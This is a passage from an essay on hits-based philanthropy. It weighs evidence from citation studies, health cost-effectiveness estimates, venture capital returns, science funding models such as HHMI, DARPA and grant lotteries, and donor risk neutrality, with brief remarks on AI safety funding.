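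Some physicists did consistently better than others, however. The researchers modelled a paper's citations as the product of two numbers, Q and p. Q is specific to the scientist and stays roughly constant over a career, while p represents the luck of each project, which every scientist draws from the same distribution. On a logarithmic scale, Q had a variance of 0.21 and p had a variance of 0.93. Since the two were uncorrelated, their variances can be added, and luck accounts for about 82% of the total variance.

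These figures imply that the best 1% of papers receive about ten times as many citations as the average paper. Papers by the 1% of scientists with the highest Q receive about three times the average, so that is the most a funder could expect from choosing the top 1% by Q without being able to foresee luck. This is still a large gain, and making more attempts is a poor substitute for choosing scientists with a high Q. According to the model, a scientist with a Q of 1.2 must write at least 100 papers to expect one with 30 citations, while a scientist with a Q of 10 who writes as many can expect one with 250. But the error in estimating Q falls below 10% only after about 20 papers, and a funder looking for unknown talent will rarely have that many to judge by.

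It is also unclear what Q measures. *Stochastic modeling of scientific impact* (2021) shows that a model in which scientists copy citations from one another's reference lists could explain the same findings, so a high Q may not reflect ability. *Hot Streaks in Artistic, Cultural, and Scientific Careers* (2017) accepts that Q explains differences between scientists but argues that a constant Q misses how a person's impact changes during a career.

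Some of the differences among the early USAID grants were also predictable. Projects were more likely to reach large numbers of people if they cost little per person, used existing distribution networks, built on established evidence and had a researcher helping to test the design. The last two traits are in tension with Karnofsky's view that a hits-based funder should not require strong evidence. But the economists found these traits in hindsight, from a few dozen grants in a field where trials are practical. A funder of basic research or policy work may have no such evidence to look for.

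### Why measured spreads are too wide

A funder who picks the highest of many estimates also tends to pick the ones with the luckiest errors. Suppose that out of 100 projects, 90 are ordinary and worth 1 each, and ten are excellent and worth 10 each. The funder's estimates are correct 80% of the time, ten times too high 10% of the time and ten times too low 10% of the time. On average, the funder will see this:

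- 1 project appears to be worth 100, but is worth 10
- 17 projects appear to be worth 10, but nine of them are ordinary, so their average value is 5.2
- 73 projects appear to be worth 1, and all but one of them are
- 9 projects appear to be worth 0.1, but are worth 1

The top project seems to hold 29% of the total value, but it really holds 5%. If the funder backs the 18 projects that look best, it will expect an average value of 15 and get 5.5. This drop is called regression to the mean. The estimates still help, because a random choice would average only 1.9.

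In the health data, for example, the 2006 report priced deworming at $3.41 per DALY, making it the second-best programme of all. In 2011 GiveWell obtained the spreadsheet behind the figure and described its five errors in *Errors in DCP2 cost-effectiveness estimate for deworming*. One error swapped the severity scores of two symptoms, so that a mild delay in children's development counted as almost as bad as blindness. Correcting all five raised the price to $326.43. GiveWell thought this was too high, but its own best guess of $30 to $80 was still about 9 to 23 times the published price.

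Estimates for malaria nets fell too. The 2006 report's estimate was 90 DALYs averted per $1,000, and Todd calculates about 6 from GiveWell's 2022 figures. He attributes most of this 15-fold drop to inaccuracy in the original estimate, and some to donors having used up the best opportunities. Nets were still among GiveWell's top recommendations.

Dickens simulated how much such errors distort the tail index. If the health estimates are typically off by 50%, the true index is about 1.15 instead of 1.11, and the top 1% of programmes account for 55% of the total. If they are typically off by 100%, the true index is about 1.8 and the top 1% account for only 13%. The larger error is plausible. Todd cites the economist Eva Vivalt, who found that a typical study's result differs by almost 100% from the average of earlier studies of similar programmes.

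How far a donor should discount an impressive estimate depends on how widely the true values of projects vary. An early model from GiveWell assumed that these values follow a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. If a donor's estimate, X, is so rough that its error has a standard deviation of X, the donor's best guess after combining the estimate with that curve is X/(X² + 1). An estimate of 1 shrinks to 0.5, but an estimate of 10 shrinks to about 0.1, so under these assumptions a larger estimate can lead to a lower best guess.

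Todd replies that the discount is much smaller if true values are lognormal, because excellent projects are then less surprising. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum post *How much do you believe your results* goes further and argues that ordinary measurement error hardly matters if the best programme is ten standard deviations above the average. This is true of errors that follow a bell curve, but not of an error like the one in the deworming estimate, which was large enough to create a false hit.

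After weighing these problems, Todd guesses that the best 2.5% of measurable programmes in a field are really 3 to 10 times better than the mean, compared with 8 to 20 times in the raw data. He thinks the full range is wider by another factor of 2 to 10, because the datasets leave out most research, lobbying and advocacy. Hits-based funders favour these kinds of work, and Todd acknowledges that his estimate for such work rests on his impressions.

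### What this implies for AI safety

None of these datasets covers AI safety. The field has no agreed unit of benefit like the DALY, and nobody can yet observe how much a piece of research reduced the chance of a catastrophe. Citations are easy to count, but they measure how much attention other researchers pay to a paper. The belief that a few AI safety grants do most of the good is therefore an inference from other fields, and Todd says it is hard to know how his results apply to areas without data.

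The inference is reasonable, within limits. The value of an AI safety grant depends on the product of several factors, including the four probabilities behind Karnofsky's early bet on the field. One of these is the chance that the technology arrives. Projects that differ on several factors could differ greatly in true value.

Errors multiply in the same way. If a grantmaker's guess at each of those four probabilities is typically wrong by a factor of two, and the errors are independent, the final estimate will typically be wrong by a factor of about four. If all four errors are in the same direction, it will be wrong by a factor of 16. Health researchers can run another trial when an estimate looks too good, but an AI safety funder usually has to decide without one.

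## How far does venture capital serve as a model?

Venture capital is the closest commercial parallel to hits-based giving, and its investors keep much better records of their results than foundations do. A venture capital firm raises a fund from investors such as pension funds and university endowments, then buys shares in young private companies. The fund gets its money back at the "exit", when a company lists on the stock market or another firm buys it.

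### How a fund profits when most of its companies fail

Suppose a fund puts $1 million into each of 30 companies, with these results:

| Number of companies | Each one returns | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 14 | nothing | $0 |
| 6 | $0.5 million | $3 million |
| 7 | $2 million | $14 million |
| 2 | $6 million | $12 million |
| 1 | $30 million | $30 million |
| 30 | | $59 million |

Two thirds of the companies lose money, but the fund nearly doubles its $30 million. It loses $17 million on those 20 companies and makes a profit of $29 million on the best one. Without that company, the fund would only break even.

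Real venture results look similar. *Venture Outcomes are Even More Skewed Than You Think* (Levine, 2014) reported data from the investment firm Correlation Ventures on more than 21,000 financings over about a decade. About 65% lost money, 10% returned at least five times the amount invested, and 4% at least ten times. Venture investors had commonly expected to lose money on only a third of their companies. Levine's *The Markets Are Great . . . but Venture Outcomes Haven’t Changed Much* (2019) found nearly the same pattern in newer data.

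Horsley Bridge, which invests in venture funds, has records going back to 1985. *Performance Data and the ‘Babe Ruth’ Effect in Venture Capital* (Dixon, 2015) reports that about 6% of the investments in those records produced about 60% of the returns. In the example above, the best two companies (7% of the total) produce 61% of the returns.

*Return to Venture Capital in the Aggregate* (Ouyang, Yu and Jagannathan, 2020) provides the best academic data. It tracks 17,242 American companies that first raised money between 1980 and 2006. By 2018, 11% had gone public, 37% had been acquired, and 23% had gone bankrupt. The rest were still private, and most of those had stopped raising money. Investment in all the companies together returned 22% a year, compared with 7% for a matching investment in public companies in the same industries. Without the best 5%, the risk-adjusted return was negative.

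A fund can easily miss the few companies that matter. If each investment has a 4% chance of returning ten times its cost, there is a 29% chance that none of 30 independent investments will do so. In *Most donors get risk wrong*, Jack Lewars (2026) applies the same rate to donors and calculates that someone who makes five grants has an 82% chance of no big hit. In practice, successes are not independent, and Liang, Koyluoglu and colleagues (2026) found in *Beyond Picking Winners* that they cluster among companies with similar founders, locations and markets. Clustering doesn't change a portfolio's expected number of successes, but it makes extreme results more likely. Grants to a single cause could cluster in the same way if they all depend on the same assumptions.

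Dixon also found that the best funds lost money on a larger share of their investments than good funds. He took this as a sign that the best investors aim for enormous successes and accept more failures. But the worst funds also lost money often. If risky funds tend to finish near the top or the bottom, the best funds will have many failures even if taking risks doesn't raise returns on average.

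### Paul Graham's argument

Karnofsky's 2016 essay acknowledged that its ideas overlapped with those in Graham's *Black Swan Farming* (2012). Graham co-founded Y Combinator, which invests small sums in large batches of new startups. He valued all the companies it had funded at about $10 billion, and Dropbox and Airbnb made up about three quarters of that.

Graham concluded that investors should pay little attention to whether a startup will probably succeed and focus on how likely it is to succeed enormously. Suppose one startup has a 50% chance of returning three times the investment, and another has a 1% chance of returning 1,000 times. On average, the first returns 1.5 times the investment and the second ten times, so the second is the better choice even though it will almost certainly fail.

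He also argued that the best ideas look bad at first, because somebody would already have acted on an obviously good one. Facebook had sounded to him like a site where college students could waste time. He admitted that most ideas that seem bad really are bad.

This makes it hard for an investor to know whether it is choosing well. The only result Y Combinator could measure quickly was how many of its startups raised money from other investors after the programme. Graham thought this number was misleading, because those investors could take much less risk. He reckoned that Y Combinator should fund ten times as many startups as they would. Only 10% of its startups would then appeal to them, or about 30% if its help tripled what a startup was worth. In the summer of 2010 the actual figure was 94%. Graham wrote that he could never bring himself to aim for 30%, even though he believed it was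 right.

His argument shows why a long shot can be worth backing, but an investor still has to guess the odds, and few people can reliably tell a 1% chance from a 0.1% chance. If the second startup's chance of success is 0.1% instead of 1%, it returns only the original investment on average, and the first startup is the better investment.

### The average fund

The fund with 30 companies looks less impressive after fees. Suppose its investors also pay the venture firm $6 million over the life of the fund, and the firm keeps a fifth of the profit. The investors put in $36 million and get back about $54 million. If the money stays invested for six years, they earn about 7% a year, which is no better than many people have earned from ordinary shares.

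Cambridge Associates' *Index and Selected Benchmark Statistics* (2026) compares the returns of 2,836 American venture funds with what investors would have earned by putting the same money into public shares on the same dates. The table shows annual returns up to March 2026, after the venture firms' fees.

| Period | Venture funds | World shares | Smaller US companies | Nasdaq |
|---|---|---|---|---|
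| 10 years | 16.0% | 12.0% | 9.9% | 17.2% |
| 20 years | 13.0% | 8.7% | 7.9% | 13.0% |
| 25 years | 9.0% | 8.9% | 9.0% | 12.1% |

Over 25 years, venture funds only matched global stocks. Over 10 and 20 years they did much better than global stocks, but no better than the Nasdaq index. Slotsky and Carneal note in *US PE/VC Benchmark Commentary* that technology companies make up about half of both the Nasdaq and the venture index. Much of venture capital's recent success may therefore have come from investing in technology rather than from picking the right startups.

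These figures pool all the funds' money, so a few excellent funds can offset many poor ones. The Kauffman Foundation's *We Have Met the Enemy … and He is Us* (2012) reviewed more than 20 years of the foundation's own venture investments. Of 100 funds, 62 failed to beat public markets after fees. Only 20 beat them by more than three percentage points a year, and half of those had started investing before 1995.

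Ouyang and colleagues found much higher returns partly because they counted the gains of all shareholders, including founders, and left out the funds' fees. They also found that returns fell after 1999.

Heavy-tailed returns therefore do not guarantee a good average return. *High-risk high-reward philanthropy*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that donors should copy venture capital because a well-performing venture fund beats a similar but more cautious one. But a donor without some evidence of unusually good judgment has no reason to expect the results of a well-performing fund.

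Donors also need a benchmark, as investors have the stock market, and a proven health charity can serve as one. The same post describes a 2018 study in which the research group Rethink Priorities compared work on seven vaccines with donations to the Against Malaria Foundation. Three of the vaccines, for smallpox, malaria and rotavirus, were more cost-effective than the charity. The advantage was only about twofold if 60% of people received the vaccine, though it reached 30-fold for smallpox if vaccination eradicated the disease. The other four were considerably less cost-effective than the charity, the worst by a factor of 40. A donor to vaccine research would have needed to choose well to do better than the charity.

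### Where giving differs from investing

Karnofsky thought many of the differences between giving and investing made a hits-based approach even more suitable for giving, partly because donors don't need to make a profit and can wait decades for results. Those two differences are a good reason to think that investors leave some valuable long shots unfunded. However, other differences make long shots less attractive to a donor than to an investor.

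The most serious difference is that an investor can lose only the money invested. A commenter on *High-risk high-reward philanthropy* pointed out that a limited company generally can't be worth less than zero to its shareholders, however much harm it causes. A donor who wants to do good has to count all of that harm. If the $1 million grant with a 10% chance of preventing 5,000 deaths also has a 5% chance of causing 5,000, its expected value falls from 500 deaths prevented to 250, half that of the grant that is certain to prevent 500. This is a reason to take less risk in fields where a mistake can hurt outsiders. The commenter's examples include projects that intensify competition between AI companies. The concern matters less for research that will probably do no harm if it fails.

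Investors can also measure their results, because each new funding round puts a price on a company and the exit determines their final return. Mark Kramer, a venture investor and foundation trustee, argued in The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Venture Capital and Philanthropy* (1999) that donors have no comparable measure of social benefit. Lewars adds that venture funds use prices to drop failing companies quickly, while donors often keep supporting failing charities because stopping would mean admitting a mistake.

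Stopping early can save a lot of money. Suppose a project costs $1 million and has a 10% chance of working. An investor who can recognise failure after spending $100,000 will spend an average of $1.9 million per success, with $900,000 going to nine failures and $1 million to the project that works. A donor who cannot recognise failure until the money runs out will spend an average of $10 million per success. This is a reason for donors to take less risk than venture capitalists, unless they can find early signs of failure that are nearly as good as prices.

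Prices are an imperfect guide to success even for investors. Kramer's example of a great success was a $10,000 investment in Yahoo that had grown to $35 million in four years, but he was writing during the internet bubble. Final results also take a long time. Carta's *VC Fund Performance* reports that fewer than 20% of the venture funds from 2017 and 2018 had paid back their investors' money by early 2026. Donors have more trouble judging their results than investors do, but the gap is smaller than the analogy's critics sometimes suggest.

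### Who gets the credit for a hit

An investor profits from a successful company even if others would have bought the same shares, but a donor should count only the impact that would not have happened without the donation. Suppose the best company in the worked example had a 90% chance of finding the money elsewhere. The fund would still receive $30 million, but a donor who had backed an equally valuable project could claim only $3 million in expected value. The donor's whole portfolio would then be worth $32 million instead of $59 million, barely more than it cost.

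This gives donors a reason to look for projects that other funders dislike, many of which are risky. Airbnb is a commercial example. Graham could not persuade one well-known investor to back it, and he thought it might have raised nothing if his contact at another firm had not happened to spend much of the previous two years studying holiday rentals. But a risky project is not necessarily neglected. Fashionable long shots can attract plenty of funders even when dull programmes with good evidence have too few. *High-risk high-reward philanthropy* also concedes that donors who tolerate risk would lose their advantage if all other donors did the same.

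Timing matters less to donors than to investors, who have to buy early because shares in a proven company are expensive. *Philanthropy's Identity Crisis*, by the charity software firm Plinth, argues that donors can wait until a programme has worked and then pay for more of it. This is a reason to take less risk, as long as proven programmes still need money. Lewars reports that GiveWell has lowered its standard for new grants from eight times its benchmark to six times as more money has become available. Proven programmes are therefore becoming a somewhat worse buy, but they have not run out. Waiting is a poor option, however, when the danger might arrive before a programme has been shown to work, as many funders of AI safety fear.

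Companies and charities grow differently too. Kramer observed that a successful startup can attract hundreds of millions of dollars from other investors within a few years, while a successful charity may depend on its early donors for much longer. Buchanan (2019), in *Giving Is Not Like Investing*, adds that charities rarely solve a problem alone. For example, a homeless shelter may need a drug treatment centre to help the same people. Both points make venture-sized hits less likely for charities that provide services. They apply less to research and policy, because a new vaccine or law can help millions of people without the original donor paying for each one. Research and policy are therefore better places for donors to take venture-sized risks.

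### Control and competition

Venture investors usually control the companies they fund. According to Kramer, they use that control to replace managers and impose difficult decisions, while a foundation can hardly force out a charity's founder. An investor can therefore rescue some risky projects that a donor could not. This gives donors a reason to take less risk, or at least to bet on people who need little supervision. Karnofsky chose the second course, recommending support for strong leaders with few conditions. Graham's experience suggests that this can work, since Y Combinator let founders decide whether to pursue an enormous success or sell early.

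Startups also change direction more freely than grant recipients can. Kramer thought a foundation might withdraw its grant if a housing charity switched to counselling. Khanduja and Buck, in *Venture Capital Has Lessons for Government and Philanthropy*, make a similar complaint about government science grants, which researchers struggle to amend when they find a better approach. Changing direction can help nonprofits too. The Pacific Legal Foundation had its greatest successes in work that its founders had not planned. Donors can allow such changes by giving money without restrictions, so this difference from startups is a weak reason to avoid risk.

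Competition gives investors a check that most foundations lack. A venture firm that keeps losing money should eventually fail to raise its next fund, whereas a foundation with an endowment can make poor grants indefinitely. A foundation that expects most of its grants to fail may also be slow to notice that its judgment is bad. Donors with no outside check on their decisions therefore have reason to take less risk.

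Competition removes bad venture investors only slowly. The Kauffman Foundation found that the typical fund it had invested in reported its best returns early and began raising money for a successor in its 27th month, long before most companies are sold or go public. The foundation put much of the blame on institutional investors, who supervised their funds poorly and believed misleading stories about the benefits of venture capital.

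## Does risk-tolerant science funding produce more breakthroughs?

Science funders resemble philanthropists more than venture capitalists do, because they want discoveries rather than profits and no market puts a price on their grants. Different funders also support similar researchers under different rules, so economists can check whether the rules change the results.

### Longer grants and tolerance of early failure

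The best evidence comes from American biomedical research, where most academic laboratories depend on the R01, the standard project grant of the National Institutes of Health (NIH). An R01 funds a specific project for three to five years. Applicants usually include preliminary results in their proposals. A panel of scientists judges any request for renewal, and a laboratory whose experiments failed may lose its funding.

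The Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), a large private charity, funds scientists instead of projects and lets them decide what to study. In the 1990s its appointments lasted five years, and it usually renewed them at least once. The first review was lenient, and scientists who failed it received about two more years of support while they looked for other funding.

*Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2011) compared 73 scientists whom HHMI appointed between 1993 and 1995 with 393 NIH-funded scientists who had won prestigious early-career awards, such as the Pew and Searle scholarships. It used award winners because HHMI's appointees were already far more accomplished than ordinary NIH grantees.

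The economists used each scientist's record to estimate how likely HHMI was to appoint them, then gave more weight to the prize winners who most resembled the appointees. They also compared how much each group's output changed, rather than how much it produced. Suppose the appointees went from two top papers each to six, while the weighted prize winners went from two to three. The estimated effect would be three papers per appointee, the appointees' gain of four minus the gain of one they would probably have made anyway.

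By this method, an HHMI appointment raised a scientist's number of papers by 39% and the number among the most-cited 1% by 96%. Each paper was therefore about 40% more likely to reach the top 1% (1.96 ÷ 1.39 = 1.41). HHMI scientists also published more flops, meaning papers that were cited less than their least-cited paper from before the appointment, after adjusting for the papers' age. Their research moved further into new subjects too.

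HHMI's scientists had more hits and more flops, as we would expect if they were taking larger risks. If HHMI had merely chosen better scientists, they should have had more hits and fewer flops. This evidence is suggestive but not conclusive, because anyone who publishes 39% more papers will probably have more flops too.

Comparing changes removes any fixed difference in ability between the two groups, but HHMI's reviewers may still have recognised scientists who were about to do their best work, from signs that a publication record doesn't show. HHMI also gave its scientists more money and prestige than an R01 does. The study is good evidence that HHMI's funding works as a whole, but it cannot separate the effect of tolerating failure from the effects of the long horizon, the freedom or the extra money.

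### Does peer review penalise risk?

HHMI's results do not show that NIH panels are too cautious. In *Does Peer Review Penalize Scientific Risk Taking?*, Azoulay and Greenblatt (2025) tested separately whether the panels penalize risk, using 103,164 cycles of R01 and equivalent grants between 1980 and 2015. They measured risk in four ways and compared how often the NIH renewed the riskiest tenth and the safest tenth of grants, after adjusting for differences between scientists, grants and institutions.

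| Sign of a risky grant | Fall in renewal rate (percentage points) | Relative fall |
|---|---|---|
| Results at the extremes, either breakthroughs or failures | 9.5 | 20.5% |
| Work that disrupts existing knowledge | 11.1 | 24.4% |
| A move away from the scientist's earlier research | 6.9 | 15.2% |
| A topic unlike those of other researchers in the field | 4.0 | 9.5% |

The penalty was larger for new investigators. The true penalty may be larger than the measured one, because the data include only projects that had already won a first grant, and panels may have rejected the riskiest proposals at that stage.

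Some penalty could be reasonable, because a panel that declines to renew a failed project may be learning from the failure. Azoulay and Greenblatt think the NIH goes too far, partly because the risky grants it renewed led to papers that patents cited more often. Panels holding risky projects to a higher standard could explain this, since the projects that pass should be better. But it could also happen under an equal standard, if a few risky projects succeed enormously and raise the average. A better test would look at the risky projects that barely won renewal.

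In the same data, however, novel grants were renewed more often, so risky work and novel work are not interchangeable. But when Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues randomly assigned proposals to reviewers in an experiment, highly novel proposals received lower scores (*Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier*, 2016). Reviewers may be warier of a new idea before it has produced results.

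Scientists may also avoid risk before any reviewer sees their ideas. Azoulay and Greenblatt cite a survey of researchers funded by Fast Grants, a rapid programme for Covid-19 research, in which 78% said they would change their research a great deal if funders placed no constraints on it. People often overstate what they would do with more freedom, but the HHMI scientists did change direction.

### How well review scores predict results

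The case for replacing panels is weaker if their scores identify the best work. In the largest study, Danielle Li and Leila Agha (2015) examined more than 130,000 funded NIH applications. Those with better scores tended to produce more citations, publications and patents, according to a summary by Nintil, a science policy blog. A score one standard deviation worse was associated with 15% fewer citations and 19% fewer high-impact papers, even after controlling for the applicant's earlier record. Panels therefore had some ability to predict hits, beyond favouring well-known applicants.

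*Funding the runners-up beats a golden ticket* (Wang, 2026) reviews several other studies that found much less. Among 6,873 grants for heart, lung and blood research, a randomly chosen grant that produced a paper in the top 10% by citations had a better score than a randomly chosen grant that did not only 52% of the time, barely more than the 50% expected by chance.

Most of this research is limited by the fact that unfunded projects have no results to measure. If panels correctly reject the worst proposals, the funded projects will be more alike, and their scores will seem less informative than they were. A temporary increase in the US research budget allowed the National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute to fund 165 projects that it would normally have rejected. Their citations per dollar were statistically indistinguishable from those of 458 projects above the usual cut-off. However, the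 institute did not choose the extra projects at random, so they may have been the most promising of those below the cut-off.

Reviewers' scores are least reliable near the funding cutoff. When researchers simulated redrawing the reviewers for an Australian grant competition, 59% of the 620 winners lost in some of the draws, and only 9% of the 2,705 applicants won in every draw. A funder can tell strong proposals from weak ones but still have little idea which of two middling ones to fund.

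### Giving one person the decision

The US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) leaves much of the funding decision to individual programme managers rather than panels. The government founded it in 1958, after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, to prevent technological surprise. DARPA hires the managers from universities, companies and the military for a few years at a time. A manager proposes a technical goal, designs a programme to reach it, and selects the teams. Outside experts may comment on proposals, but the manager doesn't have to follow the average of their scores. The manager then sets milestones, moves money between teams and stops projects that are not working.

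Azoulay, Fuchs and colleagues, in *Funding Breakthrough Research* (2019), identify flexible administration and the authority of these managers as the core of the model. They think it suits only part of science, namely research with a practical mission, on technologies still early in their improvement, in fields where the existing system of companies and funders works poorly.

DARPA and HHMI both tolerate failure, but in nearly opposite ways. *ARPA* (Fuchs 2019) contrasts the freedom HHMI gives investigators with the power DARPA gives its staff. HHMI keeps paying a scientist whose early experiments fail, while a DARPA manager can cut off a failing team and try another. The HHMI results therefore don't support stopping early. The argument for stopping early is the one from venture capital, that a funder who spends less before recognising failure can afford many more attempts.

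DARPA's reputation rests largely on famous successes such as ARPANET, the forerunner of the internet. Like the Green Revolution and the pill, these successes are weak evidence because they reveal little about how many programmes failed. DARPA has still inspired many imitators. The Cancer Letter's *ARPA-H would launch 1,000 drugs, Eric Lander promises NIH advisors* reported on plans for an American health agency with limited terms of office and the power to start or stop projects at a moment's notice. Issues in Science and Technology's *Changing the Business of Breakthroughs* makes the case for Wellcome Leap, a charitable version of DARPA, but it was written by advocates of the model rather than independent evaluators.

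There is better evidence on ARPA-E, an energy agency that made its first grants in 2009. Goldstein, Doblinger and colleagues (2020) compared 25 startups that it funded in 2010 with rejected applicants and other clean-energy startups. The funded companies later patented considerably more than every comparison group. They also did better in business than the rejected applicants, but not clearly better than the other clean-energy startups. However, ARPA-E may have picked companies that were already more inventive, and more patents don't necessarily mean more breakthroughs.

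A later study of ARPA-E by Anna Goldstein and Michael Kearney looked at programme directors' discretion in choosing projects. According to Wang, the directors preferred proposals that divided reviewers or that reviewers called creative, and the resulting projects performed no worse in the short term. This is reassuring about the harms of discretion, but its benefits would come from rare successes that may take decades to appear.

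Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) began its first programmes only in 2024, so results that could show whether its risk-tolerant model works are probably years away. Parliament created the agency in 2022 with an initial budget of £800 million, and the law lets it give particular weight to research with a high risk of failure. Its programme directors have wide discretion, like DARPA's, and one early programme put £59 million into AI safety research.

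### Backing the lone enthusiast

Karnofsky wanted few people to make each decision because he thought compromise rarely produces extraordinary grants. Some science funders have tried a milder version, the golden ticket, which lets one reviewer rescue a proposal that the rest of a panel would reject. The Danish foundation Villum Fonden has used one since 2017, and the US National Science Foundation proposed trials in its 2027 budget request.

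Carson, Graff Zivin and Shrader, in *Choose Your Moments*, found that scientists typically prefer to fund projects on which reviewers disagree more, and that this preference is strongest among those with the most expertise on a proposal. Following their preferences would change about 10% of marginal funding decisions at the NIH, but this would be useful only if it led to better research.

Wang tested this with 10,625 papers that a leading machine-learning conference had rejected between 2017 and 2024. Unlike failed grant applications, many rejected papers appear elsewhere and collect citations, so their later success is visible. Wang asked what would have happened if the conference had accepted enough of them each year to increase its number of accepted papers by 10%.

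Choosing the rejected papers with the highest average scores beat a lottery by 6.6 percentile points in citations. Choosing the papers with one unusually enthusiastic reviewer did about as well as a lottery (1.1 points worse, within the margin of error). Choosing the papers with the most reviewer disagreement of any kind was also not clearly better than chance. In this setting, one reviewer's enthusiasm added no useful information beyond the average score.

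The result counts against the simplest argument for golden tickets, but only partly against Karnofsky's. Wang had only the reviewers' scores and could not observe anyone using a scarce vote on a paper they strongly believed in. Wang also could not find citation records for three in ten of the rejected papers. The study measured average citations, whereas a hits-based funder cares about extreme successes, and a rule could find more of those even if it did no better than a lottery on average. Still, someone who wants to give individuals more power, as regranting does in AI safety, should have a better reason than the claim that panels override brilliant minority views.

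### Drawing lots

A funding lottery instead leaves part of the decision to chance. Reviewers screen out proposals that are not good enough, and a random draw then decides which of the rest receive money. More than ten funders have used or tested such draws, with 11 new cases since 2022, according to *基金申请书难分高下，多国采用“抽签”打破评审僵局* (冯, 2026), a Chinese report based on a feature in Nature.

For more than a decade, New Zealand's Health Research Council has used a lottery to award grants of NZ$150,000 (about US$87,000) for unconventional health research. Every proposal that passes the screening has the same chance. The council wanted to encourage fresh ideas and, according to Nature's *Science funders gamble on grant lotteries* (2019), did not think the traditional process suited research meant to be transformative. In a survey of applicants that Wang cites, supporters of the lottery outnumbered opponents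 by about two to one. The survey shows that scientists will accept a lottery, but it doesn't show whether the lottery finds transformative research.

The Swiss National Science Foundation uses chance much more sparingly. A statistical model turns each proposal's scores into a range of plausible ranks. The foundation funds proposals whose whole range is above the funding line and rejects those whose whole range is below it. If a proposal's range crosses the line, the panel may draw lots among all such proposals or reject them all, as 虎嗅网's *为什么越来越多科研基金，开始用抽签决定谁拿经费？* (2026) explains.

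The Swiss method avoids a flaw in the simpler design, where every proposal above a threshold enters the draw. *A Principled Approach to Randomized Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) points out that a weak proposal can then win while a clearly stronger one loses. Suppose 60 of 100 proposals pass and the funder can afford 20. The best proposal has a one in three chance, the same as the worst one that passed. This is a serious problem for a hits-based funder, but only if reviewers can recognise the best proposal.

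A German foundation for innovation in higher education uses a lottery to choose which researchers may submit a full application, and experts review only those applications. 虎嗅网 reports that the share of women among grant winners rose from 38% to about 47%, and that the estimated cost of reviewing fell by about 68%. Both comparisons are with earlier rounds, so other changes may explain part of the rise in women's share. The saving is easier to attribute to the lottery, because most applicants never write a full proposal.

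### The British Academy trial

Since 2022, the British Academy, which supports the humanities and social sciences, has run a closely watched trial of awarding small grants of up to £10,000 partly by lottery. According to the Academy's *BA/Leverhulme Small Research Grants Frequently Asked Questions*, reviewers check the quality of the idea, the applicant's record, the methods, the timetable and the costs. Every application that passes enters the draw. About 60% of applicants passed in the early rounds, and in 2025–26 the Academy made 244 awards from more than 1,200 applications. If the same share passed that year, each application in the draw had about a one in three chance of being funded.

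Thomas, Barnett and Emond (2025) estimated that the British Academy's switch to a partial lottery brought in about 500 more applicants a year. Their paper, *Did the switch to using partial randomisation at The British Academy change...*, compared the lottery scheme with two of the Academy's fellowships, which makes it less likely that a general rise in demand for grants explains the increase. One of the three researchers works for the Academy.

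The winners also became more diverse. The British Academy's *Partial randomisation trial extended after diversity of applicants and award holders increases* (2025) reports that researchers of Asian or Asian British heritage rose from 13% to 19% of applicants and from 11% to 17% of award holders. Both shares rose by six percentage points, so most of the change probably came from who applied rather than from removing reviewer bias. A wider pool might contain more unusual ideas, but nobody has yet measured this.

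The Academy extended the trial to 2028, and independent researchers are using the draw to study how a grant affects a scholar's career. Among applicants who passed the screening, chance alone decides who wins, so any later difference between winners and losers should be due to the money. This will be excellent evidence on what a small grant achieves, but not on whether a lottery chooses better projects than a panel, because testing that would require assigning some proposals to a panel and others to a lottery.

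### Can experts pick winners?

Discretion and lotteries are both responses to cautious panels, but they reflect opposite views of expertise. DARPA's model relies on a well-informed person's ability to see promise that a committee would miss, while a lottery makes sense if nobody can see enough to justify choosing among the proposals left after the weak ones are removed.

Each view could be right in different cases. The Australian and Swiss evidence supports drawing lots among proposals near the funding line, where scores contain little information. Li and Agha's results are evidence against using a lottery for every good proposal, since scores had some power to predict high-impact papers even among funded proposals. Discretion makes most sense where one person knows more than the available reviewers, which is the condition Karnofsky attached to it.

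Of these features, long horizons and tolerance of early failure have the strongest causal support, because the HHMI study measured top papers directly and had a credible comparison group. That support applies only to the two combined with generous funding and careful selection of people. The ARPA-E studies suggest that individual discretion leads to more patents with no short-term loss of performance, but they do not show that it leads to more breakthroughs. There is good evidence that lotteries change who applies, some evidence that they save work, and no evidence that they produce more breakthroughs.

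Better evidence will be hard to get, because breakthroughs are rare. Suppose 1% of ordinary grants lead to one, and a new selection method doubles the rate to 2%. A trial would need about 2,300 grants under each method to have an 80% chance of detecting even that large an improvement by the usual statistical standard, and the British Academy makes about 240 of these awards a year.

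## Should a donor be neutral about risk?

A risk-neutral donor ranks options by expected value alone, and so has no preference between a certainty of preventing 500 deaths and a 10% chance of preventing 5,000. Many people would choose the certain 500. Whether that is a mistake depends partly on whether they want a better world or want to be confident that their own money achieved something.

### One donor's share of all the good being done

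People are usually cautious with money because each extra dollar matters less to them as they get richer. A donor might feel the same way about preventing deaths. Suppose the value of preventing a number of deaths is the square root of that number, so that preventing four times as many is only twice as good. If the donor looks at the two grants in isolation, the safe one is much better:

- the safe grant: √500 = 22.4
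- the risky grant: 0.1 × √5,000 = 7.1

The risky grant would need about a 32% chance of success to match the safe one.

But other people are preventing deaths too. Suppose their work prevents 1,000,000 deaths whatever this donor does. A donor who cares about the total should ask how much each grant adds to its value:

- the safe grant: √1,000,500 − √1,000,000 = 0.2500
- the risky grant: 0.1 × (√1,005,000 − √1,000,000) = 0.2497

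The two grants are now almost equal because the square-root curve, which bends sharply near zero, is almost straight between 1,000,000 and 1,005,000. A 10.02% chance of success would be enough to make the risky grant better. The standard argument for neutrality is that even a donor who cares less about each further death prevented should act as if neutral about risk, as long as the donor's grants are small compared with all the good being done.

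Each further death prevented also probably matters no less than the one before, since the 5,000th person has as much to lose as the first. Snowden (2019) argues in *Should we give to more than one charity?* that people may be cautious with their own welfare but should maximise expected welfare when choosing for others. In simple cases, that means giving everything to the best charity instead of splitting the money.

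### What a portfolio adds

A large funder has a second reason to be relaxed about risk. With 50 independent grants like the risky one, the chance that none succeeds is about 0.5%, and on average five succeed, preventing 25,000 deaths in total.

Such a portfolio looks good even on the square-root scale with no background. A single risky grant is worth as much as preventing 50 deaths for certain, a tenth of its expected value, but all 50 together are worth as much as preventing about 23,700 deaths for certain, or 95% of their expected value.

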